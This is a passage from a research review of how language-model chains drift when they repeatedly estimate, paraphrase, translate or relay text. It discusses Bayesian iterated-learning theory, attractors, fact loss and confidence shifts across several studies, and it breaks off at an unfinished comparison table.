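With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, this is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%. So with 10% of the source at each hop, the chain keeps more than half of what set the source apart from the prior mean, while an unanchored chain would eventually lose all of it. If α were 1%, about 9% would survive. As a rule of thumb, about half survives when α is roughly as large as 1 − λ, the pull toward the prior at each hop.

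If the source is mixed into what each learner reads, instead of what it writes, the prior acts on the mixture and the surviving share falls to 47%. In both versions, the chain moves toward the prior but levels off before reaching it. The theory predicts that an anchored chain will drift a little and then stop, even though the prior is still acting on it.

A chain can also preserve its starting point without renewed access to the source, if later learners receive more and more data. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved that for a finite set of hypotheses, the amount of data only has to grow with the logarithm of the learner's position in the chain. The chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the amount of data, so the risks at successive hops shrink quickly enough that even an infinite chain has a small total risk.

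In the drug example, their formula gives every learner at least a 95% chance of still believing B if the first receives 34 sentences, the hundredth 62 and the ten-thousandth 91. These sentences have to be independent, so one summary reworded 91 times does not count as 91 pieces of evidence. Most relays of summaries pass on less at each hop rather than more.

### Loss without a direction

A more general result from information theory also predicts that chains lose information. According to the data-processing inequality, if each text in a chain depends only on the one before,

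*I*(source; text *n*) ≤ *I*(source; text *n* − 1)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. This requires no prior and no Bayesian learners. If the first summary leaves out the number of patients, no later summary can recover it from that summary alone, though a model might guess it correctly.

The inequality does not predict what replaces the lost information. It would hold whether a chain turned every article into random letters or into a story about a lighthouse. It also does not require the texts to stay accurate. If every hop swapped "effective" and "ineffective", no information would be lost, because a reader who knew about the swaps could undo them.

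A chain can become more uniform without favoring a particular outcome. *Neutral Evolution* (Blythe, 2011) describes a model in which a speaker remembers a fixed number of uses of competing words. At each step, the speaker repeats one of these uses at random, and the new use replaces another in memory. Eventually all words but one die out by chance, and different words survive in different runs.

Neutral copying and Bayesian learning can overlap, however. Blythe discusses work by Reali and Griffiths on Bayesian learners whose prior favors no particular word but can favor using one word consistently over mixing several. The prior then determines how uniform the language becomes, but which word wins is random. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* reports that chains of people gradually eliminated unpredictable variation, although each person had only a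 weak bias against it. For a chain of models, we therefore need to check whether repeated runs converge on the same result. If some stories end up with an Elias and others with a Martha, the models' shared prior might favor stock characters but neither name in particular.

### Predictions for chains of models

The theory also predicts that the least expected details should disappear first. In the drug example, belief in B has a 63% chance of surviving one hop. That chance would be 82% if A and B were equally probable beforehand, and about 8% if B had a prior of only 1%. The sentence is equally reliable in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from B's prior. This simple model doesn't account for surprising details being memorable, which seems to have protected some of them in the first few retellings by people.

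A need to communicate should work against the prior. In another version of their model, Griffiths and Kalish considered a large population in which some speakers influence learners more than others do, for example because they are better understood. If everyone has equal influence, the population ends at the prior. If, in the drug example, learners are twice as likely to learn from a believer in B as from a believer in A, the long-run share of A falls from 80% to about 61%. The equivalent in a chain of models is a check that rejects texts the next agent can't use to do its job. A check that rewards something else, such as a smooth style, wouldn't be expected to protect the facts.

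These predictions assume that language models behave at least roughly like Bayesian learners, which the proof cannot establish.

| Prediction | Why the theory predicts it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on both sides of the default move toward it. | Each hop shrinks the distance from the prior, whatever the starting point. | Texts move in only one direction, or stop at a point unrelated to the default. |
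| Rare and unexpected details disappear early. | The same evidence is less convincing when the prior probability is low. | Expected and unexpected details of similar length and importance disappear equally fast. |
| Drift is faster with tighter bottlenecks or looser tasks. | Less information or more freedom leaves more for the prior to decide. | Chains drift just as fast when models pass on more text or have to copy closely. |
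| Anchoring slows drift and stops it short of the default. | The source enters at every hop, as the prior does. | Anchored chains end in the same place as unanchored ones, although the models use the source. |
| A need to communicate preserves distinctions that the task requires. | Texts that fail are less likely to influence later hops. | Required details disappear as fast as others, although the chain rejects texts without them. |

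## Do language models converge as the theory predicts?

Chains of language models often converge, but only some behave like the learners in the theorem. When models estimate a quantity such as a lifespan, the starting value usually stops mattering after a few hops. When they rewrite a text, properties such as its toxicity move toward a common level, while the wording may get stuck in a loop or keep changing. Some chains have converged on an apparent prior that the model probably never had.

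### How long will he live?

Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins probed BERT, an older language model, with serial reproduction chains in 2022. Zhu and Griffiths were later among the first to apply the theorem to a language model. They told GPT-4 the current age of a random man and asked what age he would reach. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and GPT-4's answer and put it in the next prompt. If GPT-4 answered 80, the next prompt might give an age of 33. They ran 100 chains of 12 hops each.

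The program's rule reflects the idea that if a man lives to age *h*, we are equally likely to meet him at any point in his life. Each particular age then has a probability of about 1/*h*, and Bayes' rule gives

*p(h | age)* ∝ *p(h)* / *h*

for every *h* that is at least his current age. A learner with no expectations about lifespans, who picked the *h* that makes the age most probable, would always answer that the man dies at his current age. The ages would then shrink by about half per hop. A chain that began with a man of 80 would reach an average age of about two after six hops.

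GPT-4's chains settled after about two hops, and their most common answers matched those from chains of people. Chains for other quantities took longer to settle, from three hops for a cake's baking time to 11 for a film's earnings. GPT-4 estimated the lengths of pharaohs' reigns more realistically than people, who tend to overestimate reigns because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt.

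The protein experiment is a more important test of whether the endpoint is GPT-4's own prior, because agreement with people doesn't show that. The recovered prior predicted GPT-4's separate judgments better than a uniform prior did on three of four measures. The chains had used only samples of 16 DNA fragments, while the judgments also covered samples of 8 and 32. The exception was the typical size of the errors when the protein prevents the effect, which was 0.27 with the recovered prior and 0.26 with the uniform one. A third prior, which favors a few strong causes and which earlier researchers had fitted to human judgments, did worst on all four measures.

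This is evidence that chains can help predict how GPT-4 will answer other questions, but it is only weak evidence for the exact shape of the prior. The uniform prior did nearly as well, so most of the fit must have come from the data in the prompts.

### A false belief about coins

Zhu and Griffiths also told GPT-4 how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number in another 100. A program used the answer as the coin's bias and simulated ten new flips for the next step in the chain. Over time, GPT-4's predictions clustered near 0% and 100% heads, as they do in chains of people. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this U-shaped distribution as GPT-4's prior.

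That would be a strange belief about coins, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a model just repeats the proportion in its prompt, so that three heads in ten lead it to predict 30 in 100. The next ten flips might by chance include two heads or five, and the model repeats that proportion too. Eventually all ten flips come up the same, and the chain can't change after that. The expected number of heads stays constant from hop to hop, so if the chains start at three heads, 30% of them end at all heads and 70% at all tails.

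This is the same neutral copying that eliminates competing words in Blythe's model. It produces a U-shaped distribution even if the language model has no prior about coins. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains at 30%, 50% and 70% heads, which average 50%, so pure copying would also have produced a balanced U.

Their test can't establish whether the chains converge. They list the coin chains as having converged after one hop, although the distribution kept moving toward the extremes. The test they describe for the protein chains checks whether one set of values tends to be higher than another, so it could easily miss a distribution that spreads out equally in both directions.

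Cui and Yu's remedy is to start chains at different points and compare where they end. If a model samples from its posterior, meaning its updated probabilities, the starting point should not matter in the long run. They tried this with six models at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Where the coin chains ended |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | At all heads or all tails, in proportions that depended on the start |
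| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Around 50% heads, whatever the start |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly at low shares of heads, whatever the start |
| GPT-4o | Almost always at all heads |
| Gemma 2 2B | Toward all tails |

GPT-4o mini fitted the copying explanation closely, while the Claude and Llama models behaved much more like learners with a prior. GPT-4o is harder to classify. Its chains passed the test of different starting points, but they ended at all heads, apparently because GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads. Its chains could therefore leave zero heads but not all heads. This slight tendency to avoid one answer made GPT-4o look nearly certain that coins always land heads.

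When Cui and Yu repeated the lifespan task, each of the six models reached similar distributions from different starting points. GPT-4o mini can therefore copy its input in one task and rely on background knowledge in another. Cui and Yu didn't rerun GPT-4, so its U-shaped distribution could still be a real prior, but copying seems to me at least as likely as a prior favoring coins that almost always land on the same side.

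### Who supplies the other half of a hop?

In each hop of these experiments, the model makes only the inference, and a program generates the next data. *PriorProbe* (2026), a study of how individual people recognize facial expressions, points out that the program may generate data by a different rule than the participant assumes, which can bias the endpoint.

The lifespan task could have this problem. Suppose that half of all men die at 40 and half at 80, and a model knows this. For a random 20-year-old, a mortality table gives 40 and 80 equal probability. The formula above divides by *h*, so it makes 40 twice as probable as 80. If the model follows the mortality table, its chain will end with 80 twice as often as 40, although its prior gives them equal weight. This is because after an answer of 80, the program picks an age over 40 half the time, and the next answer then has to be 80 again.

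Real lifespans vary less than this, so the distortion would probably be only a few years. The distortion is harder to estimate for the speculative questions that Zhu and Griffiths asked next. For superhuman AI, GPT-4's median prediction was 2042. The program picked a year for human-level AI at random between 2024 and the previous answer, and nobody knows whether that rule resembles GPT-4's assumptions about the time between human-level and superhuman AI.

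Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, avoid chains altogether. They start from Bayes' rule in logarithmic form, which for two answers A and B is

log [*p(A | d)* / *p(B | d)*] = log [*p(A)* / *p(B)*] + log [*p(d | A)* / *p(d | B)*]

If the data favor neither answer, the last term is zero and the model's preference between the answers equals its prior preference. To create such a case, the researchers gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked how many places in the alphabet a cipher had shifted them. No answer was better than any other, but each model consistently favored some shifts, and different models favored different ones. A measurement like this could provide the independent estimate of a model's default that a test of drift needs.

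### Does a chain reproduce a bias or amplify it?

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies iterated learning to models that improve themselves. Developers often train a model or its successor on examples or feedback that the model wrote. Ren and colleagues divide each round of this process into three phases. The model first learns from its predecessor's examples. It then uses what it learned on a task, which rules out hypotheses that don't work. Finally, it picks the most probable remaining hypothesis and generates new examples from it.

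Ren and colleagues argue that after enough rounds, the chain concentrates on a single hypothesis, the one with the highest prior probability among those that pass the task, or at least one with a higher prior than its close alternatives. If a model gives one hypothesis a prior of 55% and another 45%, a chain of learners who sample would keep those proportions, but the chain Ren and colleagues describe would drop the second hypothesis completely.

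This is useful if the first hypothesis is right and the second is wrong, because the model becomes much more reliable while keeping the variety of examples that the right hypothesis can generate. But if both are good, the chain loses one of them only because its prior is slightly lower. If the favored hypothesis is harmful, only the task can keep it from dominating. The task plays the same role here as communication does in Kirby's experiments with invented languages.

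Amplification also requires other conditions. In the drug example, learners who picked the most probable hypothesis could split evenly despite a prior of 0.8. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't hold exactly for many real systems and present the theory as a guide to general trends.

Zhu and Griffiths assume that GPT-4 samples a hypothesis at each hop. Ren and colleagues argue instead that when a model reads examples from a copy of itself, generating the next example amounts to picking the most probable hypothesis and then sampling an example from it. The range of final answers in the lifespan chains doesn't show which view is right, because the program's random ages would produce some variety even if GPT-4 always gave the same answer for the same age.

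To test their theory, Ren and colleagues used a puzzle in which certain objects turn on a light. A model saw a few combinations of objects and whether the light was on, wrote down a rule, and used the rule to generate examples for the next model. They report that results from several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, supported their predictions. But when *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* extended the theory to fine-tuning, one property of the language first increased and then decreased, which steady amplification of a single bias would not produce.

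### Fifty rounds of rewriting

Perez and colleagues studied how models pass on texts, a very different task from estimating a number. They tested six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They started from 20 texts written by people: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. Each model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. With five chains for every combination of model, text and task, this made 1,800 chains of 50 hops each.

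One of the texts was an angry message to someone who had accused the writer of lying and sneered at his service in Vietnam. It ended by calling the other person an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the writer was calmly ending a friendship over a "lack of empathy, arrogance, and insincerity". The chain ended with an essay about authentic relationships when the task was to take inspiration from the text, and with a farewell to a dead friend when the task was to continue it.

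Automatic tools scored every text for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Toxicity was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text was rude or disrespectful, and difficulty was based on sentence length and word length. Perez and colleagues then fitted their straight line predicting final scores from initial scores. The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the line's slope.

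In every combination of model, task and property, the slope was between −1 and 1, so the line had an attractor. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell quickly to nearly zero. Length had the weakest estimated attractors. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. Positivity changed little when models rephrased texts, but texts ended up more positive in the freer tasks. Difficulty could change little after one hop but dramatically over many.

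Looser tasks produced stronger drift, as the theory predicts. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. These tasks differ in other ways too, so Perez and colleagues also asked the smaller Llama model to make anything from "very minor" to "radical" changes. More freedom again led to stronger attractors, except for length. But omission may explain some of the effect in the continuation task. The models had to output only their new text, so most of the original was presumably gone after the first hop.

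Perez and colleagues also compared the base versions of Mixtral and the larger Llama model, which had only learned to predict text, with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned versions ended with shorter and more difficult texts. Fine-tuning hardly moved the endpoints for toxicity and positivity, but it strengthened the pull toward low toxicity and weakened the pull on difficulty. The attractors therefore seem to come partly from pretraining and partly from fine-tuning, as the models' other defaults do.

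When Mistral and Llama took turns in a chain, the attractor was often, but not always, between the two models' own attractors. This fits the warning that learners with different priors need not end at the average of those priors.

### What a fitted attractor can hide

Toxicity gives the most impressive result but is a poor test of drift toward a prior. Its attractor is next to the bottom of the scale, so texts had almost no room to start below it and move up. Models that only deleted insults would produce the same line. Length and positivity are better tests because texts can start on either side of the attractor.

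Strength can also be high when the chains end far apart. If the final scores were unrelated to the initial ones, the slope would be zero and the strength would be 1, however widely the final scores were scattered. With both Llama models, the final positivity scores formed two separate clusters. Fitting a single straight line could place the attractor between them, where few texts end.

The pull at each hop can also be tiny. If a chain follows the Gaussian model, a strength of 0.5 after 50 hops corresponds to a λ of about 0.986, so each hop removes only 1.4% of the remaining distance. An ordinary test with one summary would probably miss this and could even rank models in the wrong order. In the inspiration task, Mistral's texts were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama model after one hop, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine.

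Perez and colleagues found that attractors estimated from the first ten hops roughly predicted the texts after 50 hops, and that results were similar with 100 starting texts and with differently worded instructions. But all six models are now old, and two of the newer ones, GPT-4o mini and the larger Llama model, had weaker attractors than most of the others. Current models might preserve texts better, so the attractor strengths in this study are not a good guide to how fast today's chains drift.

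### Loops and endless paraphrases

A chain's scores can settle while its sentences keep changing. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) examined the exact wording. They had four small models rephrase the first sentences of 450 documents, taken from collections of books, film scripts and BBC news, 50 times each.

With greedy decoding, most chains soon entered a loop. Qwen 2.5 7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", and Llama 3.1 8B between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins". These loops violate the theorem's conditions for convergence to the prior. The chains converged on paraphrases that kept most of the starting sentence's meaning, rather than on text the model would write regardless of the input.

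Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produced far more variety. Geng and colleagues extended these chains to 500 hops with GPT-4o mini and found an average of 104 to 163 different sentences per chain, depending on the collection. In the last 50 hops, 66% to 76% of the chains still produced at least one sentence that had not appeared before. At most 11% had settled on three sentences or fewer.

Longer starting sentences generally led to more paraphrases, although this relationship was weak or absent for film scripts. Alternating between two models or two instructions increased variety, but some sentences still recurred. When the models rephrased whole paragraphs, they rarely repeated a paragraph exactly but often repeated individual sentences.

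Geng and colleagues also used the first half of each 500-hop chain to estimate the probabilities of moving between common sentences, then calculated how often each sentence should appear in the long run. These predictions matched the second half less well than the sentence frequencies from the first half did. Even after 500 hops, the chains had not reached a stable distribution.

This is consistent with Perez and colleagues' findings, because a text can stay polite through hundreds of different wordings. A claim of convergence has to specify what converges, since 50 hops can be enough for a general property but far too few for the text itself.

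### Pictures and captions

Similar chains can alternate between images and text, with one model describing an image and another drawing a new image from the description. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) followed chains that began with photographs of people, elephants, toilets, trains, apples and fire hydrants. Like the rephrased sentences, the images sometimes entered cycles. Every category averaged between 1.6 and 2.0 cycles per chain.

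The chains lost some subjects more often than others. From the tenth generation on, fewer than 40% of the images in the toilet chains still showed a toilet. Fire hydrants disappeared in a similar way, while the other four subjects were better preserved. Yet toilets were the most stable category by the measures of how much the images and descriptions changed, so a chain can apparently lose its subject and still score as stable.

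*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) measured how similar each image was to the one before it. In chains about people's emotions, the similarity was generally above 0.75 (out of 1) from the second iteration on, so the changes became small quickly. Chains from different starting images may still not have approached each other, because each could have settled near its own starting point, as Qwen's sentence about the prologue did.

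### Do the models have priors?

Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that models have priors, citing work that describes language models as role-players and as superpositions of cultural perspectives. If that work is right, a model may have different expectations in each role a prompt evokes, with no single prior behind them.

Convergence can't settle this question, because it doesn't require Bayesian inference. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, show that a language model with a finite vocabulary and context window is equivalent to a Markov chain with finitely many states. They derive results about its long-run distribution from this fact alone. But even with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only ten, the Markov chain has about 10<sup>47</sup> states, so the existence of a long-run distribution reveals little about what a chain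 will do in 50 hops.

Defenders of the Bayesian approach make fairly modest claims. Zhu and Griffiths assume that GPT-4 is approximately Bayesian and call for more research into whether it is. Cheng and colleagues treat the prior as a compact description of a model's preferences, which is useful if it predicts the model's answers. They explicitly do not assume that language models use Bayesian inference.

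By that standard, the evidence is better for estimates than for texts. The prior from the protein chains predicted GPT-4's other judgments, though a uniform prior did almost as well. The chains of rewritten texts have no comparable check. They all started from human writing, so they don't show how toxic, difficult or long the models' texts on the same subjects would have been without a source. "Attractor" is therefore a safer word than "prior" for what these chains move toward.

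## What happens to facts and expressed certainty when models relay a text?

When models relay a text, most facts disappear if each model decides what is important, but nearly all survive if a capable model has to pass on everything. In one large experiment, cautious and overconfident texts both moved toward moderate confidence as models relayed them. This shift is better evidence of drift toward a default than the loss of facts is.

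### A library budget after 100 hops

Ghafouri and Ferrara told Gemini 3.0 Flash to share "the important parts" of each message, without mentioning accuracy or length. They set the temperature to 1, and after 100 hops another copy of the model rewrote the result for a human reader. The first of their five studies tracked facts, the second tracked certainty, and the others covered competing viewpoints, political arguments and emotions.

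The first study used an invented news article. In it, the city of Riverside plans to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries after a 6–3 council vote. Councilman Robert Tran calls the schedule unrealistic and expects costs to rise, because a 2019 parks project went 40% over budget. The article also mentions 35 new jobs and a survey in which 62% of residents supported the plan.

Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details in this article and checked which ones were still there after each hop. About two thirds disappeared within the first 20 hops. The number then settled, and an average of 8.8 details remained at the end. Some kinds lasted much longer than others:

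| Type of detail | What happened over 100 hops |
|---|---|
| Place | Survived in every chain |
| Organization, money, quantities | At least half survived |
| People, dates, the vote count | Roughly a quarter to a half survived |
| Percentages, durations, quotes, claims, hedges | Less than a quarter survived, and half disappeared within one to three hops |

Names and numbers were among the first things Bartlett's participants lost, but Gemini preserved the sum of money and the quantities well, probably because it didn't have to remember them. Hedges disappeared faster than almost anything else, and half were gone after one hop.

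This is mainly evidence of omission. The instruction was to make a selection, and the texts became much shorter but stayed on the same subject. The study used only one starting article, so it couldn't show whether different articles became more alike. Ghafouri and Ferrara also didn't compare the final texts with what Gemini writes about library budgets by default. The rewrite for a human reader restored almost nothing, as we would expect from the data-processing inequality.

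One of the final texts does contain changes that omission can't explain. It dates the project from January 2024 to September 2026, almost three years, but the original described a two-year project and gave no year for the January start. It also warns of "potential budget overruns of up to 40%", although the 40% referred to the old parks project. It turns Tran's complaint about the schedule into "a high probability of schedule delays" and doesn't mention Tran.

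A count of surviving details can easily miss such changes, because the 40% figure is still there. Bartlett noticed similar changes when an omission forced later participants to make sense of what remained. Once the parks project has disappeared, a reader will naturally connect the 40% to the libraries. In one of the other studies, a post about a new job in Seattle even gained a search for housing near the city's light rail line. So Gemini sometimes filled gaps with plausible material, but Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't measure how often.

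They also recruited about 200 people online to read either the original library article or this final text. Readers of the original answered an average of 3.24 out of four factual questions correctly, compared with 1.69 for readers of the final text. The final text didn't mention the number of jobs or who had objected to the schedule, and only 2% of its readers knew the first and 1% the second. Most remembered the budget and the level of public support.

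The second group rated the information as less sufficient for forming an opinion, so they seem to have noticed that something was missing. Their support for the project didn't differ significantly from the first group's. Everybody in the second group read the same text, one of 100 the chains produced, so these results are better evidence about that text than about relays in general.

### Confidence from both sides

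The second study used the ten passages about artificial sweeteners, which ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. In one of the most cautious, any connection to weight is "merely hypothetical", while in the most certain, weight loss is a "biological certainty".

The passages' assertiveness scores spanned 4.81 points before the first hop and 0.60 points after 100 hops. The four most cautious passages rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the five most assertive fell by 1.3 to 2.6. Chains that began with assertive passages still ended slightly higher, at about 4.5, than those that began with cautious ones, at about 4.3.

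These results pass two of the tests for drift toward a default. Different starting points converged from both sides, and the endpoint was well away from either end of the scale, unlike the toxicity attractor in Perez and colleagues' chains.

However, Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't independently measure Gemini's default level of confidence. The endpoint of 4.4 could be that default, or it could be the score of any short message that has lost its strongest expressions of certainty and doubt.

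Two of the final texts help distinguish between these explanations, although both had also gone through the extra rewrite for a human reader. One chain began by calling it an "irrefutable fact" that sweeteners cause weight loss. The final text describes them only as sugar substitutes that people use to reduce calories and manage their weight. Gemini added no hedge, but it removed the boasts and turned a claim about what sweeteners achieve into a description of what people use them for.

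The other chain began with a vague, very cautious passage speculating that people's preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". In the final text, "recent research" suggests that sweeteners may disappoint because people typically make up for the saved calories later in the day. The original mentioned neither recent research nor a time of day. This looks much more like a model drawing on what it learned about diets in training.

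The chains converged on a similar level of certainty but not on the same answer. Both texts express moderate confidence, but one presents sweeteners as helpful and the other doubts that they work.

Readers preferred the relayed versions. On a seven-point scale, trust rose from 3.56 to 4.30 for the cautious passage and from 3.19 to 4.36 for the assertive one. Ghafouri and Ferrara worry that relays make text seem more authoritative than it should. But they had deliberately made the originals sound strange. Few people would write that it is "perhaps theoretically possible to view artificial sweeteners as vague alternatives to sugar", so readers may have just liked normal prose better. It is also reasonable to trust the assertive passage more once its boasts are removed.

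The result for the cautious passage is more worrying. Readers rated its confidence as more appropriate after the relay (4.74) than before (3.72), even though the final version attributed a specific explanation to research that the original never mentioned.

### Translating back and forth

Translation chains are a better test of whether models change facts they should keep than chains in which models pass on the important parts of a text, because a translation shouldn't leave anything out. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times, using 150 passages each from news articles, book summaries and film scripts. The two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, were small.

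In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a £50,000 car. After ten round-trip translations through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock had come loose. After 100, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion. The change from pounds to dollars might reflect a model default, but it could also be an ordinary mistranslation that persisted in later rounds.

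To measure factuality, Mohamed and colleagues split each English version into small claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original. The score is the share of claims that the original supports, so it falls when a translation changes or invents something, but a translation that only leaves something out can still get a perfect score. Ghafouri and Ferrara's first study instead measured how much of the original survived.

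For the news articles, the average slopes of the factuality score were:

| Language between the English versions | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These slopes are useful for ranking the chains, but they can't be the average loss per round trip over the whole chain, because at 0.038 per trip a score of 1 would fall below zero within 27 trips.

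Mohamed and colleagues suspect that languages with less training data cause more distortion. Similarity to English could also matter, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A shared alphabet doesn't fully explain the differences, since Vietnamese also uses Latin letters but did worse than the three European languages.

Combining Llama and Mistral in one chain didn't reliably help. With French, the mixed chains did slightly worse than either model alone, while with Thai they ended between the two. When chains passed through both French and Thai on every trip, factuality fell close to zero, reaching 0.063 after ten trips and 0.04 after 100. With four languages per trip, it was 0.054 after ten trips.

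Mohamed and colleagues conclude that more complex chains distort information faster. But a chain through four languages takes five translations, while a chain through two takes three, so the extra loss may come from the additional translations. They also found that adding a third model, Gemma 2 9B, slowed the loss in translation chains, but the same three models together produced the steepest decline when the task was to rephrase English text.

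Mohamed and colleagues found that stricter prompts preserved more facts. They compared a plain request to translate, their usual request to preserve all the meaning, and a strict version that also forbade the model to add, omit or modify any details.

Temperature also mattered. In Llama's French chains, a temperature of almost zero caused a small loss in the first two trips and hardly any after that, whereas at a temperature of 1 the text was still getting worse after 100 trips. The stability at low temperatures probably comes from loops like those Geng and colleagues found when models rephrased sentences.

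These chains clearly did more than omit facts, but they aren't evidence of drift toward a prior. A series of random errors can also turn a lorry driver into a bus, and Mohamed and colleagues compared each text only with its own original, not with texts from other chains.

### Passing on every fact

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested whether a stronger model can avoid such losses if its only job is to pass everything on. Each chain began with a brief containing twelve invented facts, for example about a software migration: who owns the task, when it is due and what nobody is allowed to do. At each of six hops, a model had to reissue the complete brief in a fixed format. There were five formats:

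- free prose
- prose with an instruction to include every fact and keep names, numbers and codes unchanged
- JSON, a common data format, here with six fixed headings
- triples, where each line consists of a subject, a relation and an object
- key-value lines, where each fact gets its own label

The stronger model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. Prose with the precise instruction kept all of them and used about a quarter fewer tokens than JSON. Zeng also gave the model an extra task, explaining at each hop which part of the brief was most urgent. This made the messages 24% to 53% longer, but any effect on the share of facts kept was smaller than two percentage points.

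Slow losses can add up over chains longer than six hops. Free prose was the only format that kept losing facts throughout, and it lost 0.4 points in total between the first hop and the sixth. If that rate continued, it would lose about 8 points over 100 hops, still far less than the 66% of details that disappeared from the library article.

Zeng then repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model that fits on an ordinary computer. Much more went wrong:

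| Format | Facts left after hop 1 | Facts left after hop 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with precise instruction | 96% | 82% |
| JSON | 80% | 75% |
| Triples | 82% | 61% |
| Key-value lines | 77% | 62% |

Free prose lost the most after the first hop, almost 22 points.

The table separates two kinds of loss. Encoding loss occurs at the first hop, when the model turns the original brief into the required format. For the small model, this was much harder in JSON than in prose. The later loss occurs when the model copies a message already in that format, and here JSON did best by a wide margin. Zeng calls this later loss "drift", but it includes any loss after the first hop, so it isn't necessarily movement toward a prior.

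JSON's fixed headings may protect facts by keeping each one in the same place from hop to hop. Key-value lines, which don't have fixed headings, had a similar encoding loss to JSON but lost about three times as much after the first hop. Another possible explanation is that the small model saw more JSON in training. Zeng estimates that JSON would overtake the carefully instructed prose after nine or ten hops, but didn't run chains that long.

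Some errors were more serious than missing facts. In three of the formats, the small model's messages contained the right names and numbers slightly more often than the grading model could correctly answer questions about those details. Zeng suggests that the small model kept the details but mixed up how they related to each other, as with the 40% in the library text.

None of this shows how well the formats preserve uncertainty, because every fact in the briefs was certain. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the usual messages between agents carry a decision but not the doubts behind it. A barely confident agent and a completely confident one can send identical JSON. If the format has no field for uncertainty, a possibility will be passed on as a fact even when the message is copied perfectly.

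An obvious remedy is to record uncertainty in a separate field. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), chains of five models passed on each claim with its source, its evidence and a label showing whether the evidence supported it. These chains added fewer unsupported statements than chains that passed on only text. But the labels don't verify the claims, so if the first model wrongly labels one as supported, the others will receive the wrong label too.

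### Why a wrong name survives

In another experiment with the small model, Zeng used a program to replace a task owner's name with another plausible name after the third hop, for example Felix Okafor with Hassan Petrov. The chain then continued for three more hops, once with the wrong name and once with the right one.

The wrong name was still there at the end of 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The right name survived in 86% to 100% of the unaltered versions, so the model copied both about equally well. The error did no detectable harm to the other eleven facts.

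The models copied the mistake faithfully and could not have corrected it, because nothing else in the brief indicated the real owner. A more reliable format only makes the error more likely to survive. Key-value lines lost the most wrong names, but they were also bad at keeping correct facts.

The result doesn't contradict the theory of drift toward a prior. A model has little reason to expect Felix Okafor rather than Hassan Petrov, so its prior wouldn't lead it to change either name. The listener who heard "bear" as "pear", by contrast, had strong expectations about what people buy at a farmers' market. To test whether models make similar changes, an experimenter could replace a five-day deadline with a 500-day one and see whether the models change it to a more typical length. If they did so regardless of which deadline was correct, they would fix some errors and introduce others.

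### How much depends on the instruction

The studies so far differ in their models and texts as well as their instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a review of research that uses language models to simulate groups of people, describes an experiment that varied only the instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo relayed 20 short texts over 15 hops, with five chains per text. In one version, each agent was told to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". In the second, this phrase was left out, and in the third, agents were told to make the message as inaccurate as possible.

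Similarity to the original fell significantly faster without the request for accuracy. The difference was about 0.011 per hop on a scale where 1 means the same, which would add up to roughly 0.16 over the chain. The chains with no request for accuracy didn't differ significantly from those that were supposed to be inaccurate, but the difference was fairly close to significant (*p* = 0.079), so this doesn't show that they were equally bad.

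The accuracy instruction is a flaw for the review because it hides how the model would behave without it, but it is encouraging for anyone who wants a reliable relay that a few words can help so much. However, GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a similarity score can't distinguish missing details from drift.

A request for accuracy can also backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told DeepSeek to avoid inaccuracies, the number of its summaries with broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87 out of 100, but the number fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The wording may be partly responsible, since the instructions that worked well for Zeng and for Mohamed and colleagues specified what the model had to keep. But "as accurately as possible" is no more specific than "avoid inaccuracies", and it helped GPT-3.5. The task probably matters more. A model can relay a message accurately by copying it, but to summarize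 it has to leave something out, and it may not treat a missing qualification as an inaccuracy.

The same difference in tasks is the most likely reason for the very different results of the relay studies:

| Study | Task at each hop | Model | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
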